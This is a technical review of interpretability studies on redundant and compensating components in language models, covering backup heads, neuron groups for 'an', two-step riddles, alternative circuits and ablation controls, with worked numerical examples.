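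One counterweight is a neuron in layer 23 of Llama-3-8B whose output lowers the scores of words such as "lie". On true statements, its own term is −0.011 and its γ is −0.032. The formula gives a contribution of −0.043 in the intact model, −0.011 with the core at the midpoint and +0.021 after a full swap. The same two constants produce all three values, so the change of sign doesn't show that the neuron switched roles to preserve the verdict. In Gemma-2-9B, a similar neuron's measured contribution goes from −1.42 to +0.47.

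Of the 81 directions downstream of the core, 68 have a slope γ that differs reliably from zero. Of these 68, 52 are counterweights and 16 are relays. Most of the 81 are single neurons, and the rest are channels of attention heads or combinations derived from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues chose these directions because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold for other parts of the models.

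A reliable slope shows that the contribution depends on the dose, but doesn't show that the relationship is linear. A line fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 typically predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 to within 9% of each direction's range, but a curve through the same three points had about one-sixth of the squared error. The linear law is therefore an approximation, and responses level off beyond a full swap. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes checked.

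Ahmad and colleagues also applied the test to GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. Of these, the negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the size of the next. Two heads listed as backups, 10.1 and 10.6, had no reliable slope. The remaining head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they controlled 10.7 as well.

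### Whether the two accounts disagree

Gong and colleagues describe backup heads that are inactive until the name movers fail, whereas Ahmad and colleagues describe a constant response. Both descriptions can fit the same head. If a head's own term is 0.1 and its γ is −0.1, it contributes 0 in the intact model, 0.1 at a dose of 0 and 0.2 at a dose of −1. Ablating only this head in the intact model would show no effect, even though the head follows the same rule at every dose.

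Partly reducing the name movers' outputs can show whether backup heads respond gradually or switch on abruptly, and Gong and colleagues' own data favour a gradual response. They reduced the outputs in steps of 25% and measured how much the margin then fell when they ablated a backup. The average fall grew in almost equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. But this is an average over eight heads and many sentences, so individual heads could still switch on abruptly at different points.

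Even an exactly straight line would not show whether the backup itself reacts. In the max(*A*, *B*) example, if *B* stays at 1 while *A* falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, the effect of removing *B* still rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The backups in GPT-2 small do react, with outputs that grow by about 15% when the name movers are removed, but redundancy doesn't require this. Six neurons in Llama 3.1 are redundant without reacting to damage.

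Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call the effect. The remaining factual disagreement is whether some components have no connection to the core's signal in the intact model and switch on only after damage. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not rule this out. Head 10.6 is a possible case, because Gong and colleagues saw its direct contribution rise from 0.07 to 0.21, while the dose test found no reliable slope. But the two tests removed different heads in different ways and measured different quantities, so their results do not strictly conflict.

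Under either account, an auditor's first step is to remove the units already found and test the others again. This can reveal a backup whether it switches on after the removal or was responding all along. Under the dose account, it also helps to record negative effects as well as positive ones, because removing a counterweight alone can strengthen the behaviour, so an auditor may find some counterweights in the intact model. The dose account also favours matched pairs of inputs and several doses over a single replacement value, although these take more work to set up and not every behaviour has a natural opposite.

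Conditional co-ablation needs an initial set of heads to remove. In GPT-2 small, starting with one name mover head was enough, giving an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.74. If two heads are perfect substitutes, removing either one alone has no effect, so testing heads one at a time can't identify this initial set.

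## Six neurons in Llama 3.1 that promote vowels after an

In November 2026 Shilov and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, described a way to search for groups of units without starting from a known unit. They looked for neurons that repeatedly matter on the same texts, then removed or kept each group as a whole. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by other Goodfire researchers, makes the wider claim that single neurons are readable, and is covered in a later section.

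The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, far too many to test every possible group.

### Finding neurons that matter together

The search, called neuron community discovery, has three steps:

1. **Score the neurons.** For each of ten million prompts, mostly excerpts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, take the model's most likely next token. A neuron's attribution score is the size of its activation times the gradient, which is the rate at which the token's log probability changes with that activation. Record the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
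2. **Link them in a graph.** Count how often each pair of neurons appears in these lists for the same prompt, and link the pairs that appear together far more often than chance predicts.
3. **Divide the graph into groups.** A standard program, the Leiden algorithm, looks for sets of neurons with strong links to one another.

In the first step, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 scores 0.6. For the second step, suppose two neurons each appear in the lists for 1% of the ten million prompts. They would appear together by chance about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appear together 1,300 times, the count is more than nine standard deviations above chance, which exceeds the minimum of eight that Shilov and colleagues required.

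In the third step, a setting called the resolution controls how finely the algorithm divides the graph. The researchers used six resolutions, pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which scored highly on more than 20% of prompts. They never specified which behaviours the program should look for.

### Three tests on the word "an"

Shilov and colleagues then ran three zero-ablation tests on new prompts, changing activations only at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. They listed in order the layers containing a group's members and tested every run of consecutive entries in that list, so a group could pass in some of its layers and fail in others. If a group had members in layers 2, 5 and 8, they would test layers 2 and 5 together, but not 2 and 8 without 5.

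One group passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction was "essential". Without the group, it was "crucial", which fits the meaning but is ungrammatical after "an".

A closer test used the group's six neurons in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, one per layer. Its 8,000 prompts all ended in "an" and were drawn regardless of whether the group had passed the test on them. The table gives the results.

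| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in the six layers | KL divergence needed to pass | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the group necessary? | The six members | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Are the layers necessary? | All except four always-on neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |
| Is the group sufficient? | All except the six members and the four always-on neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers are enough to preserve most predictions. Removing the six changed the probability of the model's first choice, which averaged 0.57 beforehand, by an average of 0.42. Keeping only the ten changed it by 0.08. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. A few predictions stayed the same without the six, mainly in common expressions such as "to give you an example".

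The median damage from removing only the six neurons was greater than from removing nearly every neuron in their layers. The larger removal also switches off other neurons, some of which may promote words that don't fit after "an".

All three tests set activations to zero, and Yavuz found that this can merely remove a steady signal that an answer depends on. That is less of a worry here because the group passes almost exclusively after "an". A stronger check would replace the six activations with their values on prompts ending in "a". The next section describes this kind of content-matched control.

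### All 64 combinations

Shilov and colleagues tested all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed, to see how the neurons work together. In every run, they kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers off, except the always-on ones. The experiment therefore measures what the six can do without those other neurons, not how the intact model responds to losing one of the six.

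The mean KL divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons on and 4.56 with all six off. Switching off any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07. This was true even of the neuron in layer 14, which on its own lowered the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Switching off the neurons in layers 14 and 5 together raised the divergence to 0.65, and switching off the one in layer 12 as well raised it to 2.20.

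Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The neurons make unequal contributions to the same behaviour, and each can partly replace the others.

Contributions that add up can produce nearly the same pattern. Suppose the model chooses only between words that start with a vowel and words that start with a consonant, and let *x* be the score for the first kind minus the score for the second. The probability of a vowel is then 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Suppose also that *x* is −4 when all six neurons are off, that the neurons in layers 14, 5 and 12 add 4, 3 and 2, and that the other three add 1 each.

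With all six neurons on, *x* is 8 and the probability of a vowel is 99.97%. Without the layer 14 neuron, *x* is 4, but the probability is still 98.2%. Without both the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons, *x* is 1 and the probability drops to 73%. The table compares this made-up example with the measurements.

| Neurons kept | Measured mean KL divergence | KL divergence in the example |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 0 |
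| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.02 or less |
| All but layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| All but layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 | 1.31 |
| Layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 | 0.31 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| None | 4.56 | 4.01 |

The contributions in the example are guesses that roughly fit the data, so the match is not evidence that the model works this way. If contributions simply added, the layer 14 neuron would do better than the layer 5 neuron when paired with the layer 12 neuron, because it does better alone. But the layer 5 and layer 12 neurons together did at least as well as the layer 14 and layer 12 neurons. This may be because earlier neurons influence later ones, or because different prompts rely on different neurons.

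The experiment recorded only the model's predictions, so it does not show whether the remaining neurons change their outputs when one is switched off, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

Shilov and colleagues expect the neurons in some groups to repeatedly reinforce one or two shared directions, which would make several neurons redundant parts of a simple computation. A single direction is plausible for this concept. Kim and Lee (2026, *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*) studied how three smaller models choose between "a" and "an". They trained a classifier to tell vowel sounds from consonant sounds using embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter a model.

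Kim and Lee trained the classifier on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". It was right on 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", across the three models. After they removed the classifier's direction from the embeddings, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation. Moving an invented token along the direction switched the models' preference from "a" to "an". Neither study tested whether the six neurons in Llama 3.1 write along such a direction.

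### What a one-at-a-time audit would report

Under the conditions of the 64-subset experiment, removing any one of the six neurons adds no more than about 0.01 to the KL divergence, whereas removing all six adds 4.50. An auditor who removed them one at a time and flagged any whose removal brought the divergence to 0.7, the study's threshold for necessity, would therefore flag none. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would not change the result.

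Even removing the neurons in layers 14 and 5 together gives only 0.65, just short of the study's threshold, so an auditor would need to remove a third neuron to get a clear result.

Measuring the margin between vowel words and consonant words might detect the effect of removing a single neuron. In the made-up example, removing the strongest neuron halves this margin, *x*, from 8 to 4, while the probabilities barely change. The 64-subset experiment gives results only as KL divergence, so we don't know whether the margin would detect the effect of removing one of the real neurons.

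An ordinary audit also starts from the intact model, where single removals could do more damage. If the other neurons in the six layers lowered *x* by 3 in the example, the intact score would be 5, and removing the strongest neuron would give a divergence of 0.28 instead of 0.02. Other neurons could also provide more backup and make the effects smaller. The near-zero effects are therefore solid evidence about the isolated group but only suggestive evidence about the intact model. Six more ablations per prompt, with everything else left on, would show how large the effects are in the intact model.

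### A copying group with one critical neuron

Other groups are less redundant. One consists of seven neurons in four layers between 23 and 27, and helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. Given a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe" that ends with "should check the", the intact model assigns almost all its probability to "Delta" as the next word. Without the group, it predicts "location" instead.

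Shilov and colleagues ran the same kind of subset experiment on this group. Removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model was almost sure of a token, a divergence of 7.37 means the token's probability fell to about 0.06%.

An auditor who removed one unit at a time under these conditions would flag the layer 23 neuron. This would not show that the neuron does the copying alone, because removing one necessary unit also destroys the whole behaviour under the AND rule. Comparing the two groups by their largest single effects would also be misleading, because the auditor would find a large effect for copying and none for "an", although the model depends on both groups.

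### How many predictions the groups explain

The search found thousands of groups. Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if some group passes all three tests on it in at least one layer. By this measure, the groups explain 10.3% of new prompts. These explanations are partial because they cover only what the tested layers contribute to the prediction. The share falls to 8.7% if a single group must pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3% if it must pass in at least twelve. Groups of up to 16 neurons explain 6.7% of prompts in at least one layer.

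Some groups would pass by chance, because the program tries thousands of them on many sets of layers. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups while keeping each group's size and layers the same. In a separate run that built the groups from one million prompts, the shuffled groups explained about 3% of test prompts, compared with about 10% for the real groups.

A language model sorted the groups found at one resolution by function. Common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42.3% of the groups, and another 19.5% suppressed a particular word. One pair of neurons in layer 29 suppresses "fractions", and removing the pair raised that word's probability in one sentence from 0.21 to 0.74. An auditor who looks only for lost abilities would miss such a group. Grammar accounted for 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted groups explained,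 because a rule like the one for "an" applies often.

Retrieval and computation, which includes recalling facts, made up only 3.7% of the groups. This is consistent with *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, in which Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Shilov and colleagues suggest that a model may have a small group of neurons dedicated to a computation that is frequent and needs an exact answer, because separate neurons reduce interference from other functions. They did not test this idea, and they note that their search finds frequent behaviours more easily.

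### What the search can miss

The search covers only the last token of each prompt. When the model completes "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers at earlier positions and others may add them at the equals sign. The search could find only those at the equals sign.

At each resolution, the Leiden algorithm also puts every neuron in exactly one group. If a neuron serves two behaviours, the algorithm groups it with its partners for one and leaves it out of the group for the other. Pooling six resolutions helps somewhat, because the same neuron can have different partners at each.

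The attribution scores are another source of error. Feucht and colleagues had already linked 28 neurons in layer 18 to addition, but only 17 of them were among the 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer. These scores estimate the effect of a large change in an activation from the effect of a tiny one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that most of the resulting error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, not from the unit itself.

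In the made-up example, removing the strongest neuron lowers the log probability of a vowel by 0.018, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.0013. This error matters less for group discovery because the search compares neurons only within a layer, so a neuron with a low score can still make the top five.

Redundant units can also receive high scores. On a sorting task in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), ablating components with high gradient scores one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1%, but ablating them together lowered it by 43.8%. These scores are useful when searching for groups, but would mislead an auditor who read them as the effects of removing single units.

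The results also vary with the choice of prompts and resolutions. The search may miss a small group responsible for a behaviour, for instance because the ten million prompts contained too few examples of that behaviour.

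## A two-step riddle: different groups of neurons that change the same answer

The group of neurons behind "an" came from a search over millions of texts. Researchers also pick out a group for one striking example and show that removing it changes the model's answer. Yavuz examines such a case from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay by Cammarata, another Goodfire researcher. The language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the villain. Without 18 neurons associated with the film, it answers "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

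The experiment shows that the 18 neurons affect the answer, but not whether fewer would be enough or whether other neurons would also work. Yavuz investigated both questions in smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one, whereas a group of 18 has 262,144.

### Patching in the first step

Yavuz's version of the riddle is "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Answering it takes two steps. The main character is Simba, and Scar killed Simba's father. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, Simba, the bridge. Yavuz wrote 20 questions of this form, called chains. Another is about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, with France as the bridge and Paris as the answer.

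The three models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) answered nearly every individual step correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 full questions. They typically failed by giving the bridge as the answer, such as Denmark when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Yavuz kept the chains that a model answered correctly, with the correct answer ahead of the bridge by a margin of at least 1.

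For each chain, Yavuz ran the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of 12 neurons into the run on the full question, at the last token. To choose the 12, Yavuz ranked neurons by a gradient estimate of their effects and patched the top 300 one at a time. The 12 were the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimate, so that neurons with weak individual effects could be included. An answer flips when the margin falls below zero.

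| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching the 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped chains where subsets with no shared neuron each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

When the patched models wrote out their answers, 9, 9 and 8 of them began with the bridge.

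Patching typically raised the bridge's score by 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7, so it pushed the models towards "Simba" as well as away from "Scar". Some of this effect comes from disturbance alone. When Yavuz took the 12 values from the full question of a different chain, patching still removed a median of 85% to 92% of the margin, though the amount varied widely between chains. Values from the matching first step removed 152% to 189%. Disturbance alone can therefore nearly erase a model's preference for the answer, and the matching content makes the model prefer the bridge.

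The neurons affect their own chain more than other chains. When Yavuz also patched them in other chains' questions, using those chains' own first steps, the margin fell by only 9% to 18%.

### A few neurons are usually enough

In the Lion King chain, the smallest subset that flips the answer has four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. A single neuron is enough in eight of the 28 flipped chains. In the other 20, no neuron in the group flips the answer alone. Each group includes the strongest of the 300 neurons that Yavuz patched individually, so none of those 300 does either. An auditor who patched these neurons one at a time and recorded only the answer would see no change in most chains.

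An auditor who recorded the margin would do better, because the effects of individual neurons accumulate. The sum of the single-neuron effects, multiplied by about 0.8, explains 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons departed clearly from this pattern, although the low-precision arithmetic in these runs could have hidden small interactions. The group therefore resembles the units that share the load in the small network more than the redundant neurons for "an".

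### The role of the margin

Even when the neurons and their effects stay the same, whether a group looks unique depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer. Suppose patching any of four neurons lowers the margin by 2, and the effects add. If the margin is 3, patching any two neurons flips the answer, so the four can be split into two separate pairs that each flip it. If the margin is 5, flipping the answer takes three neurons, and any two sets of three must overlap. If the margin is 7, it takes all four.

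More generally, if effects add and none is negative, two subsets with no shared neuron can each flip the answer only when the whole group's effect is more than twice the margin. The group's effect was typically about 1.5 times the margin in Qwen and 1.8 to 1.9 times in the other two models. Two such subsets can still exist when the ratio is somewhat below two, because the real neurons' combined effect is smaller than the sum of their individual effects.

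Yavuz's results fit this arithmetic. Subsets with no shared neuron each flipped the answer in 13 of the 15 chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after inspecting the Qwen results, which these counts include, and choosing a cut-off this way tends to exaggerate a contrast. Qwen also had the largest margins, so the comparison mixes differences in margin with differences between models and questions. A larger margin plausibly makes such flips less common, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

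Yavuz identified the separate subsets by the margin and did not check the text they produce. Yavuz did check four other subsets, all from Qwen's Lion King chain. Each made the model write "Simba", but all four contain the same two neurons.

Changing either subset of neurons flips the answer, so the right answer depends on both staying intact. The subsets are therefore not spare copies of each other. If they were, changing only one would have no effect, as under the OR rule.

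### A false positive about capital cities

The capital-city experiment in the first section used the same kind of group in Qwen3-0.6B, and it shows how convincing a misleading result can look. Zeroing the group's 12 neurons had a larger effect than zeroing random neurons, and the neurons' individual effects were almost perfectly additive. The effects also carried over to rephrased questions, and on ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons cut the margin by 24%, close to the original 27%.

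The same neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the two options. A neuron that matters most whether the answer is Paris or Stockholm, and whether it is option A or B, is unlikely to carry either piece of information. A test using the neurons' values from other capital questions supports this, because the margin moved by about 1% at most, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter.

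The zero-ablation result therefore shows that the answer depends on these neurons' steady signal, but it is a false positive for the stronger claim that they store knowledge about a particular capital.

A made-up example shows why random neurons do not expose the error. Suppose each unit of activation in any of three neurons adds 0.4 to the margin.

| Neuron | Activation on the Paris question | Activation on another question | Fall in margin after zeroing | Fall in margin after using the other value |
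|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Specific to Paris | 2.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Zeroing the steady neuron has the same effect as zeroing the specific one, and both effects are much larger than that of zeroing the random neuron. The random control tests only whether the chosen neurons matter more than typical ones. Yavuz had selected the chosen neurons for their large effects under zero ablation, which favours neurons with large activations, so they were almost certain to pass this test. The last column distinguishes the two kinds of neuron because the replacement changes only what differs between the questions.

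This kind of replacement is a content-matched control, and what it can detect depends on which inputs the replacement values come from. All of Yavuz's values came from capital questions. If the neurons signalled "this is a two-option question about capitals", those values would have preserved the signal, and the control would not have detected it. The control also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy.

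### How often zeros mislead

Zero ablation does less harm when a unit's usual activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero ablation with mean ablation of units that respond to grammar. In five families of models with average activations near zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Zero was also far outside the normal range for the capital-city neurons.

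The three usual replacements for neurons' activations, which are zeros, means and values from an alternative input, can also lead to the same conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, removing the neurons most important for one kind of task harmed performance on that kind more than removing neurons chosen for other kinds. This result held with all three replacements.

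That comparison uses a different control, a group that matters for another task. Li and Subramani applied it to circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, most of which had outperformed random sets of the same size. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits, or 5.4 points with a second search method. The components were important, but their importance was mostly shared across tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more task-specific, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of each example's circuit.

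### Two circuits with little in common

Yavuz looked for alternatives within a group of 12 neurons. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched all of GPT-2 small on the earlier task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They described circuits by their edges, the connections through which one head or MLP block receives another's output. Their method works like Gao and colleagues' pruning, but it switches edges on or off instead of nodes and sets the omitted edges to zero. It then repeats the search with an extra penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges.

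This produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of about 32,500. They share 96 edges, 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Each circuit, run alone, scored the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence.

The overlap is low partly because the search was penalized for reusing edges. Without that penalty, the circuits from two searches with different random starts overlapped by 18.5%. The test was also lenient, since a circuit only had to rank one name above another. With a different search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when they had to get the names right, but by 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

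The two circuits also have 64.2% of their components in common, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes. Random sets overlap this much because each circuit uses roughly 70% of all components. An auditor who switched off whole heads would therefore often disable parts of both circuits.

The circuits are also not independent copies. Removing either one from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing, although most of the other circuit was still in place. Some of the 96 edges they share may be essential to both, or the remaining parts of the model may make the wrong name more likely.

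### Three edges, none of them indispensable

Chen and colleagues then looked for a common core. Eleven edges appeared in every circuit they compared, and these were enough for over 90% accuracy. Three of them alone gave 86.7%. These three form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output. The table shows the model's accuracy when they removed these edges and left everything else on.

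| Core edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model still does the task almost perfectly after losing any one of the three edges, but it usually picks the wrong name after losing any two. Testing one edge at a time would therefore suggest that none of them is needed. The chain alone cannot explain this pattern, because removing one edge already breaks it and removing a second should do no more harm. The extra damage must involve other routes through the same components.

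Head 10.7 is also one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. With nearly all other edges at zero, it has no signal to direct its attention, so it could attend evenly to the whole sentence. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", producing the right answer without the steps that Wang and colleagues traced in the intact model. If the three-edge circuit works this way, zero ablation both created and revealed the solution.

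Whether the core as a whole is essential depends on how broadly one defines the task. When Chen and colleagues barred their search from using any of the three edges, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. But when they split the sentences into two tasks, according to whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, the search found good circuits without those edges.

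### Several mechanisms or several descriptions

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model contains many competing mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. They support this with a counting argument. Suppose 20 edges each contribute a whole number from 1 to 100 to a score. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them but only 991 possible totals, so at least 187 choices must share some total. A real model has far more edges, and when its answer leads by a comfortable margin, the totals need only be close, not equal.

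The argument shows that different sets of edges can have nearly the same effect, but not that either set does the task, because both could give the same wrong answer. The theorem instead assumes that the reduced model's scores stay close to the full model's. The evidence that both circuits work therefore comes from the experiments, which cover only two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, interpret similar findings differently. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a word from earlier in a random sequence. Circuits found with rare words had different edges from circuits found with common words, but they worked about as well on either kind. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude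 that the search picks one of many equivalent descriptions of a single computation. As a check, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

Both studies support the conclusion that different lists of edges neither prove that the mechanisms differ nor identify a unique one. Their results conflict on whether the common core is the real mechanism. Chen and colleagues' eleven edges fit the view that there is a single computation, but the circuits that avoid the three-edge core count against it, at least for the narrower tasks.

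The search method can affect which components end up in a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani's two methods found circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks that overlapped by only 23% for the same task. The circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

### Saying where a concept is stored

Saying that a model stores a fact in certain neurons implies that those neurons carry the fact's content and that other units do not. Removing those neurons and comparing the effect with that of removing random ones establishes neither point. A content-matched control can support the first. Supporting the second requires searching for other groups that also change the answer. Yavuz searched only 12 neurons each time and found separate subsets that each flipped the answer in 17 of 28 chains.

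A fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons behind a fact generally represent concepts related to it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" to facts about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Because both facts need that name, it would be misleading to say that the model stores either fact in this neuron.

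Yavuz recommends that anyone presenting such a group also report a content-matched control, the sizes of the subsets sufficient to produce the effect, and the original margin. Without these, "removing these 18 neurons changes the answer" describes one intervention that works, and others may work just as well.

Yavuz did not test the 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B, which was too large for the available hardware, so the results do not refute Goodfire's example. The models tested had at most 1.7 billion parameters and contributed no more than 11 chains each, with one random group per question. Patching only the last token would also miss computation at earlier tokens in the question. The selection favoured neurons with clear individual effects, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination or whose effects cancel. Other groups that flip the answer may therefore exist outside the 12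 neurons tested, including in the chains where Yavuz found no alternative.

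## Effects too small to measure, and removing directions instead of neurons

Yavuz picked neurons with clear individual effects, but many neurons have effects too small to measure. Mishra (2026) encountered this problem in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, a study of pruning, which reduces the computation a model needs by deleting its least important parts. The study covers four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, which solve school mathematics problems by writing out their steps before the answer. One of the smaller models has 250,880 neurons.

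The first difficulty is choosing which words to score. The written steps usually end by stating the answer, so the model predicts its final answer almost perfectly, which leaves little signal for ranking the model's parts. When Mishra deleted attention heads according to their effect on the final answer, the two smaller models solved 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points fewer problems than when the ranking used the written steps. The neuron experiments therefore measure how much each removal raises the model's loss on its written steps, where loss is the average negative log probability per token, in nats (natural-log units).

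### The measurement floor

Computers round the numbers they calculate with, so even a meaningless change can slightly alter a model's output. Mishra's models ran in bfloat16, a number format that can represent values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. To measure the effect of rounding, Mishra made a sham perturbation, a change about as large as a rounding error, and recorded how much the loss changed. This gave a measurement floor of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ nats.

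The median effect of removing one neuron was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, about a quarter of the floor. Rounding alone could therefore account for the whole measured effect for at least half of the neurons tested. Similarly, *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that removing one weight from a large image classifier changed accuracy by little more than noise.

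An effect below the measurement floor isn't necessarily zero. If removing any one of the 250,880 neurons raised the loss by 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats and the effects added up, removing all of them would raise it by about 6 nats. That would divide the typical probability of the correct token by about 400.

More precise arithmetic can make smaller effects measurable. Yavuz repeated the capital-city experiment in a 32-bit format because the bfloat16 scores were too coarse to show the effects of single neurons.

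### Agreement between two halves of the data

Mishra also ranked neurons separately on each half of the problems to test whether the measured effects were reproducible. The table shows the rank correlation between the two halves for single neurons and for groups removed together.

| Neurons removed together | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
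| 100 | 0.781 |

For single neurons, the ranking from one half of the data barely predicts the ranking from the other. For groups of 100, the two rankings largely agree, and for larger groups the correlation stays above 0.8. These correlations are rough, because the one for groups of three is negative and two halves of the same data have no reason to rank groups in opposite orders.

Removing neurons in larger groups helps because the effects are bigger, while the rounding error in one measurement stays about the same. The typical effect becomes just large enough to measure when a group has about 100 neurons. But the auditor then learns only that the group matters, not which of its neurons do.

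Neuron scores can still be useful for selecting groups of neurons. Removing the top-ranked 1% of neurons raised the loss by 0.70 nats, while removing random groups raised it by at most 0.085. A rank correlation weights every neuron equally, so it can be close to zero even if a small minority of neurons have large, stable effects. An auditor looking for that minority would also have to correct for testing so many neurons, a problem covered in the section on search methods.

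### Cancellation and redundancy

For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the effect of removing the whole group with the sum of its members' single effects. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the measured single effects summed to a decrease in all 50, so the signs disagreed in 90% of groups. The joint effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum. In contrast, effects were nearly additive in Yavuz's groups of 12, but those neurons had effects large enough to measure.

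Mishra attributes the disagreement to cancellation. In the simplest case, units have large effects in opposite directions when removed one at a time, but a small effect when removed together. This is almost the reverse of redundancy, where the single effects are small and the joint effect is large. In the table, *A* and *B* are both 1, and removing a unit sets it to 0.

| Output | Effect of removing *A* | Effect of removing *B* | Sum | Effect of removing both |
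|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: max(*A*, *B*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cancellation: *A* − *B* | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy with interference: max(*A*, *B*) − 0.1*AB* | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.9 |

Cancellation alone cannot explain Mishra's result. If the units' effects add, the joint effect equals the sum of the individual effects, even when some of them cancel. The joint effect and the sum can have opposite signs only if the units interact or the sum contains an error. The last row shows such an interaction. Two redundant units interfere slightly, so removing either one helps a little, but removing both does great harm. The opposite signs therefore do not rule out redundancy.

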